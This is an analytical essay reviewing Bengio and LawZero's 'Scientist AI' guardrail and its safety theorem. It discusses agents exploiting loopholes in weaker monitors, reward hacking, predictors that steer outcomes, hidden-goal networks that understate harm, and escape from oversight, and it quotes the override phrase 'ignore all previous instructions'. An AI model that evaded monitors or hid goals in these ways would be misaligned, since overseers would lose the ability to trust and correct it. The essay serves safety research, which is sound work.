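One remedy is to use a cautious estimate instead of the best guess. With an exact posterior, the 2024 bound holds for all actions at once, so it holds regardless of the amount of search. If the posterior is only approximate, the guardrail could use the upper end of an uncertainty range. Aouad and colleagues review similar ideas in reward modelling. In a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a policy that relied on the best-fitting reward model could fail where one that used a pessimistic estimate succeeded, provided the data covered the relevant answers. The title of another paper they cite says that ensembles of reward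 models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

A second remedy is to use more compute on the actions that matter most. The agent's final choice is an obvious candidate for Bengio's run-time sampling, because the optimiser's curse applies to the action selected, and thoroughly checking one action in 100,000 adds little compute.

Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful and the guardrail misses 1% of those, so f is 10^-4. A second check with the same miss rate and independent errors would reduce f to 10^-6. The probability that at least one of 100,000 candidates is harmful and passes would fall from 99.995% to 9.5%. A third independent check would reduce it to 0.1%. But if all the checks come from networks that miss the same theory, the second and third add almost nothing.

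The third remedy is to give the guardrail more compute than the agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a guardrail needs less compute than a general AI system because it specialises in predicting harm. Discussing the small networks that companies now use as monitors, he also said that an agent smarter than its monitor could find a loophole. Both statements can be true if specialisation makes up for the guardrail's smaller size. That seems plausible for common harms like a tank rupture, but less so for an agent whose plans involve many fields, because the guardrail must then understand the plan to predict the harm.

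More compute doesn't help when creating a problem is far easier than solving it, as in the factoring example. But the guardrail can also have the advantage, because checking a plan for a known flaw may be much easier than inventing the plan.

Bengio conceded in the interview that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because an imperfect guardrail will always have gaps. His answer is to avoid creating the adversary by training the agent and the guardrail together, as two uses of one network. Developers can then train the agent not to push into areas where the guardrail is uncertain, which would move it from the bottom row of the last table towards the top one. Joint training doesn't help with agents that somebody else has trained, such as the existing AI agents that he proposes to monitor first.

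He also wants the network to output a confidence interval with each probability, so that the guardrail can reject questions it can't answer reliably. He said he has a recipe for training the network to do this, though the mathematical guarantees don't formally require the intervals. The interval is itself an estimate, so a wide enough search can find actions for which both it and the probability are wrong. Developers would need to test whether the two tend to fail together, as they probably would in a network with a missing mode.

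Joint training may also bring back the optimiser's curse when an agent chooses between actions. Bengio described building an agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate would again favour actions whose chances the network overestimates. The effect would disappear if the network matched P_n exactly, and shrink if developers limited how many actions the agent compares. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover agents built on the predictor or queries designed to mislead it.

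### Cost, competitiveness and speed

If safer systems are much more expensive or less capable, companies may not use them. Rob Wiblin raised several versions of this objection when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours.

Bengio said his design uses the same kinds of networks and training algorithms as current AI systems and differs only in its training objective and in how it presents the data, so he didn't expect its cost to differ significantly. Wiblin suggested that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the compute, since developers would have to train two models, and Bengio agreed.

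This estimate covers building an estimator the same size as the agent, not reaching a particular accuracy. If each tenfold increase in compute halves f, doubling the compute lowers f by only about 19%. Extra sampling for difficult actions would increase the compute needed to run the estimator and delay an agent that needs an answer within seconds.

Bengio expects his system to be more capable than current ones of the same size, because it has to reason through explicit statements and look for causes, which should help when conditions change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if this were true. Bengio replied that companies don't really understand the proposal, whose mathematics he had not yet published, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the current method. That may well explain why companies haven't tried the idea,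 but it doesn't show that the idea would work.

Wiblin also raised an old worry that a system which only predicts will be less capable because it can't run experiments. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, so an agent built on it could choose useful experiments while the guardrail blocks harmful ones. The predictor could also learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. Its weakness would then be caution, because in fields where the data contain few established facts, it might often give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Bengio considers this the right behaviour, but it could lead a guardrail to block a lot of useful work.

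The objection about speed is harder to answer. The mathematical guarantees require training a network from scratch, and matching the capability of the leading agents this way would take about as much compute as they use. Bengio said that LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, can't afford this. It had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. He wants to start by training models of fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuning larger existing models on the new objective, though the fine-tuned models would lose the guarantees. He hopes that companies or governments will pay for a full-scale version if either kind proves more honest without losing capability.

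His plan is to have something useful at every stage, starting with a guardrail that companies could add to their existing monitors. He admitted that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to this first version, but the guardrail would still reduce the risk somewhat and allow time to develop the stronger version. But the early guardrail would face the hardest conditions, because it would be the smallest estimator in the plan and would have to check agents that other people trained with reinforcement learning.

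Wiblin pointed out that many safety researchers prefer to patch current systems. If patches cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they achieve four times as much as a perfect method that later removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should try both, since his approach would cost a fraction of what companies spend. He added that even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable to him. He acknowledged that his approach might not be ready in time and that current methods might work.

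## Could training produce an estimator that understates harm systematically?

Developers always stop training before a network matches the posterior exactly, so any network they use will make some errors. How much harm these errors do depends on which estimates are wrong. Suppose an agent at the chemical plant proposes five actions that together would cause a gas leak: disconnecting a sensor, editing the log, postponing an inspection, closing a relief valve and filling a tank. The leak happens only if the guardrail allows all five. Suppose also that the network estimates the risk of 1,000 actions, including these five, and badly understates it for ten. If the ten errors are random, the chance that they include all five actions is about 1 in 33 billion. But a network that has never learned how the plant's safety equipment works together might get all five wrong for the same reason.

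Developers can't tell these two networks apart by their average loss, which depends on the number and size of the errors but not on whether they together form a plan. A network might also understate harm because it has a goal. Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Such a network could be accurate about almost everything and understate the risk only of actions that serve its goal. The safety theorem in their 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous network, whatever the reason for its errors.

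### Accurate predictions that steer

A network can influence the world even if its predictions are perfectly accurate. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who has to predict how the team will do. He can be accurate by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

The 2026 paper has a cleaner example, a random walk. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the network announces the probability of a move to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% makes itself true. If the network announces 70%, the chance of a move to the right becomes 70%. (The inequality printed in the paper would make it 30%, but the surrounding text describes the self-fulfilling version, and the argument works for both.)

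Every announcement in that range is exactly right, so accuracy doesn't determine what the network will announce. It could announce 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. The counter would drift to 10 and stay close to it, and no test of accuracy would detect a problem.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues require that the training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network not favour a network because of the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out keeping whichever saved version proves most accurate after release, because a version could be more accurate if its answers made the world easier to predict.

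The network still learns to predict the consequences of its answers, which a guardrail must be able to do. *By Not Desiring*, LawZero's non-technical overview, compares the ideal to the law of gravity, which predicts where an apple will fall regardless of who is sleeping under the tree. One way to meet the requirement is to train the network's beliefs about causes on the fixed dataset, then train its predictions about the future to follow from those beliefs. The training algorithm blocks errors in the predictions from changing the beliefs.

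The paper also defines consequence-invariance formally, using swaps between possible futures. A swap σ exchanges futures that have equal prior probability and leaves the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, training is as likely to turn network σQ into σQ′ as it is to turn Q into Q′. The exact posterior P_n has a similar symmetry, because the data lie in the past and the swaps preserve the prior.

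In the random walk, one such swap exchanges left and right. Let b(z) be the announced probability of a move to the right from position z, minus one half. A network with the symmetry must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

The network that steers towards 10 has b(5) = b(−5) = 0.25, so it breaks the rule. But a network that steers towards 0 satisfies it, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A network that steers towards 10 from positive positions and towards −10 from negative ones also satisfies it. If reaching 10 is the harm, that last network still causes it about half the time.

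Bengio and colleagues give a second example in which the positions form a circle and the counter starts at a random point. The positions are then interchangeable, so a network with the symmetry can't steer towards any of them. The protection therefore depends on how many equally probable alternatives the harmful outcome has, and on whether the network's language can describe them. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. A tank rupture has no obvious equally probable counterpart, so it is unclear how much the formal property would help prevent one.

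The formal definition is also hard to check from a network's behaviour, and they have not shown that following the practical rule satisfies it. The rule also applies only to a single training run, and observations made after release can enter the dataset for the next run. If a company kept developing whichever version its customers liked best, it would be selecting networks by their consequences even though each run obeyed the rule.

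### Dangerous predictors

The 2026 guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks how likely a certain recipe is to produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The network's answer is 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

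When several answers are equally correct, as in the random walk, ordinary program code picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest estimated risk. The network doesn't make the choice because a hidden preference could influence it.

A network is a dangerous predictor if deploying it, even with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of harm by a total of more than A_safe compared with a system that always abstains. The designers choose A_safe. If they set it to 0.69 and harm would occur 1% of the time under constant abstention, a network is dangerous if deploying it raises that rate above about 2%.

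This definition uses probabilities from P_n, so a network can cause harm without counting as dangerous if the posterior also gave that harm a low probability. Even a network that matched P_n exactly could count as dangerous if many individually acceptable answers added up to more than A_safe. Bengio and colleagues assume this doesn't happen.

### The theorem and its proof

Training involves chance, since a network starts with random parameters and sees its data in random order. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

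probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, we sort all possible networks into narrow bands by loss. Among untrained networks with random parameters, R_shell is the highest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within any band.

Here is an invented example with three bands.

| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Share of trained networks in the band | Dangerous share after training |
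|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10^-7 | 10% | 2 × 10^-7 |
| Middle | 10^-6 | 60% | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Low | 2 × 10^-7 | 30% | 10^-5 |

R_shell is 10^-6, from the middle band. Training raises the dangerous share by factors of 2, 20 and 50, so C_bad is 50 and the theorem's limit is 5 × 10^-5. The actual probability, which is the average of the last column weighted by the third column, is about 1.5 × 10^-5.

The proof generalizes this calculation. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad times the share before training, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed a limit that holds for all of them. The proof also requires that training never produce a kind of network that had zero probability at the start.

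The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any property of networks, including harmless ones. Its relevance to safety depends entirely on the two factors, C_bad and R_shell. Requiring C_bad to be small is also close to assuming the conclusion, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. If R_shell were 10^-20000 and training still produced a dangerous network one time in ten, C_bad would be at least 10^19999. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once its requirement on C_bad is granted, and say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

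LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the central result as an argument that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small". The theorem doesn't give a number, so "extremely small" depends on the separate arguments about the two factors.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gave an earlier version of the sparsity argument. He argued that networks with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. This alone isn't reassuring, because accurate networks also occupy an exponentially small part of that space and training finds them anyway. The 2026 version is better because it compares networks with the same loss.

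Appendix B of the paper works out the idea geometrically. We can treat a network's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question the network might answer. The loss fixes the arrow's length, and its direction shows which questions the errors fall on. In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely. If there are d questions and a harmful plan depends on m of them, an average share m/d of the squared error falls on the plan's questions. The probability that this share is at least v, where v is above m/d, is at most

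exp(−(d/2) × D)

where D is the binary relative entropy between v and m/d, the same formula that gives excess log loss. The table takes a million questions, of which the plan needs 10,000, so the average share is 1%.

| Share of the error that makes a network dangerous | Limit on the fraction of dangerous networks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10^-31,000 |
| 2% | 10^-850 |
| 1% | None |

These limits are small until the required share approaches the average, and then they disappear. A network with a higher loss has more total error, so a smaller share of that error may be enough to let the plan through. R_shell is the worst case over all bands, so it includes networks with very high losses.

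An untrained network that outputs about 50% for everything gives the same estimate of harm whether the system acts or abstains, so the rise in log-odds is zero and the guardrail allows everything. This does little damage if the guardrail is checking only the network's own useless answers. If it is checking a capable agent that someone else has trained, it would let every harmful action through. Nearly every network in that band would then be dangerous, R_shell would be close to 1, and the theorem would give no protection.

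Bengio and colleagues point out that starting training with outputs near 50% makes dangerously low estimates less likely. That helps a guardrail with a fixed threshold, but not one that compares acting with abstaining. Developers could reasonably leave out the high-loss bands, since nobody would deploy an untrained network, but they would then have to show that dangerous networks have become rare by the time the loss is low enough for deployment.

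The full bound in Appendix B has four terms in its exponent:

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

The last term, dΨ, is the rarity that comes from geometry, about 72,000 in the first row of the table. The other three terms reduce it. N is the number of patterns of error that could cause the harm. K_μ measures how much more often real random networks have dangerous errors than idealized ones do, and K measures how much training adds. Bengio and colleagues expect these three terms to grow with the number of questions the plan needs, not with the much larger number of all questions. The plan in the example needs 10,000 questions. If the three terms came to 5 per question, they would total 50,000 and the bound would still be tiny. At 8 per question, they would total 80,000 and the bound would exceed 1.

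### Errors with a shared cause

Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy at the start. Causing it takes a long period of gradual influence, for example 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the networks in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20000.

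They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose some networks have a single flaw that makes them misjudge every critical reply. In each row below, the chance of any one error is still 1%.

| Share of networks with the flaw | Share that makes all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| None | 10^-20000 |
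| 10^-100 | 10^-100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |

An error rate of 1% shows only that the probability of making every error is at most 1%. If a shared cause produces all the errors with a probability of 10^-3, the probability of making every error is about 10^-3, and independent errors add almost nothing to it. Even a shared cause with a probability of 10^-100 would contribute more than the independent errors.

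A network could have a flaw like this if it missed the theory that people become dependent on a chatbot, as in the earlier example of a missing mode, or if it ignored the part of the question that states whether the chatbot sends its reply. Suppose each reply raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the guardrail blocks anything that raises them by 0.05 or more. A guardrail using P_n would block every reply, but one using a network that gives the same estimate whether or not the reply is sent would allow them all. After 100 replies, the log-odds would be 10 higher, and a 1% risk would have become more than 99%.

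The flaw would barely increase the loss. If the network's estimate is halfway, in log-odds, between the two correct estimates, its excess log loss on these questions is at most about 0.0003 nats, and only about 0.00001 nats while the risk is near 1%. If harm questions make up 1% of training, the flaw adds at most about 3 × 10^-6 nats to the average loss. A second rule that stopped the conversation when the overall risk was high would catch this particular flaw, provided the network still estimated the overall risk correctly.

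Bengio and colleagues recognize the general problem in Appendix B. They write that dangerous networks can be far more common than the simple geometry implies if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions where changing the network barely affects the loss. The flaw above is an error of that kind.

They reply that broad errors usually raise the loss, which moves the network into a different band, and that training must give harm questions a minimum weight so that errors on them affect the loss. They also point to the Explainer, the second network, which proposes relevant statements and puts the reasoning into words. A network with a hidden goal would either reveal it in those explanations or need many coordinated errors to hide it, and incoherent explanations would raise its loss. They argue that if the evidence suggested a malicious agent was at work, an accurate posterior would include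 that possibility in its harm estimate, making the guardrail more cautious.

These replies are more convincing for a deceptive network than for an ignorant one. A deceptive network has to maintain a false story across many questions, while one that never learned the difference between replying and staying silent does not. An auditor who read the ignorant network's explanations would find no sign of a goal. The definition of a dangerous predictor covers both kinds of network because it doesn't depend on why the errors occur.

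### Whether training favours dangerous networks

Even if dangerous networks are rare among random ones, training might select them. Bengio and colleagues argue that it won't favour them much, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal about which networks are dangerous. Training responds only to properties such as the size of the gradients, the curvature of the loss and the remaining errors, so it would favour dangerous networks only if those properties happened to be related to danger.

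They propose checking this by taking networks with matching losses and testing whether those quantities predict which ones are dangerous, using some measurable substitute for danger. If the quantities do predict this, C_bad may be large. The check is useful, but the substitute may differ from the danger developers are worried about.

Chris Mingard and colleagues provided some indirect evidence in 2020, when they compared networks trained in the usual way with an estimate of what random networks would do if they happened to fit the same data. On small image and text problems, the functions that were probable in one group also tended to be probable in the other, which suggests a modest C_bad for ordinary properties. But both groups strongly favoured simple functions, and ignoring part of a question is simple for a network. Such a flaw could be fairly common in both groups, which would mean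 a large R_shell.

If a deceptive network with a hidden goal predicts as well as an honest one, they have the same loss, so training doesn't directly favor either. Training could still produce one more often because it is simpler or closer to the starting point. The honest network seems simpler, since both need an accurate model of the world but the deceptive one also needs a goal and a strategy for hiding it. I know of no measurement that settles which one training produces more often at the scale of a useful estimator.

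### Looking for counterexamples

Bengio and colleagues propose looking for counterexamples to the sparsity claim by training many networks from independent random starting points and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous networks. Finding none would not confirm that R_shell is small.

The test is hard to run in practice because R_shell is a share of untrained networks, and untrained networks almost never have a low loss. A network that guesses at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions has a probability of about 10^-301 of getting them all right, so nobody can collect a sample of low-loss networks by drawing random parameters. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics, or adding noise to training so that the parameters move among networks with similar losses. These methods might estimate the share, but they could easily miss a small region of dangerous networks.

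The definition of danger also refers to P_n, which nobody can compute for a realistic problem. The experiments would therefore have to use small worlds, such as the two theories about the tank, where an exact posterior is available. Researchers could train thousands of small networks and count those that let a harmful plan through. If 3,000 runs produced no dangerous network, then by the rule of three the probability of getting one would probably be below 0.1%. That would be useful evidence about that small world, but 0.1% is far larger than 10^-20000.

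### Which harms the theorem covers

The sparsity argument applies to harms that need many errors or very large ones, but filling a corroded tank takes only one error. If 1% of the networks in a band misjudge that action badly enough, 1% of them are dangerous, regardless of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The argument is therefore strongest for long, elaborate plans, such as a gradual escape from human oversight, and weakest for a single irreversible action, where safety depends on the accuracy of one estimate.

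The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, misleading queries, manipulated data or priors, or agents built on the predictor. It applies to only one predictor at a time. If several companies ran separate predictors that responded to each other's answers, each could stay within its own limit while their combined effect exceeded it. Bengio and colleagues leave that case to future work.

LawZero expects some familiar adversarial tricks to fail. The training data would record an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote, so the network should not treat it as a command. This is a good defence against commands hidden in text, but it doesn't protect against someone who searches for an action whose risk the network estimates wrongly.

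Appendix A has a fallback result for readers who doubt the requirement on C_bad. Under this result, if a guardrail using P_n is safe, a network that converges to P_n becomes safe too. The step from accurate estimates to safe decisions has a small gap. If P_n puts an action exactly at the threshold α, the guardrail using P_n blocks it, but a network whose estimate is even slightly lower allows it. Designers can close the gap by setting the threshold slightly lower.

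That result needs an accuracy guarantee, which the main theorem does not provide. A small R_shell and a small C_bad would make it unlikely that training produces a network whose errors add up to a disaster, but they would not limit how often the network is wrong about a particular action. A guardrail needs both a low chance of such disastrous errors and accuracy on individual actions, and the 2026 paper assumes convergence to get the accuracy.

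### Responses and plans since June 2026

*AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a complement to checks on the whole system. In one of its examples, an AI agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before deployment. The paper recommends supplementing these estimates with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". Such controls are most valuable when the estimates share a flaw. For example, a limit on how long a user can talk to a chatbot still works when the network misjudges every reply.

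Most criticism has concerned the broader proposal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the June paper, objects that the proposal does not adequately address what would happen if it succeeded. This objection is about how people would use an honest predictor, which neither factor in the theorem addresses.

LawZero does not appear to have published an implementation of the full design, so there are no measurements of R_shell or C_bad, even for small networks. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

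According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. If LawZero builds it by fine-tuning a language model, the guarantees no longer apply, because the sparsity argument starts from networks with random parameters, which therefore have no goals. A language model has already learned to imitate people, and usually to please them. Its errors about harm could be coordinated from the start, and R_shell would have to describe fine-tuned models instead of random ones. The 2026 paper suggests that experiments with fine-tuned models could still provide evidence about the design's advantages.
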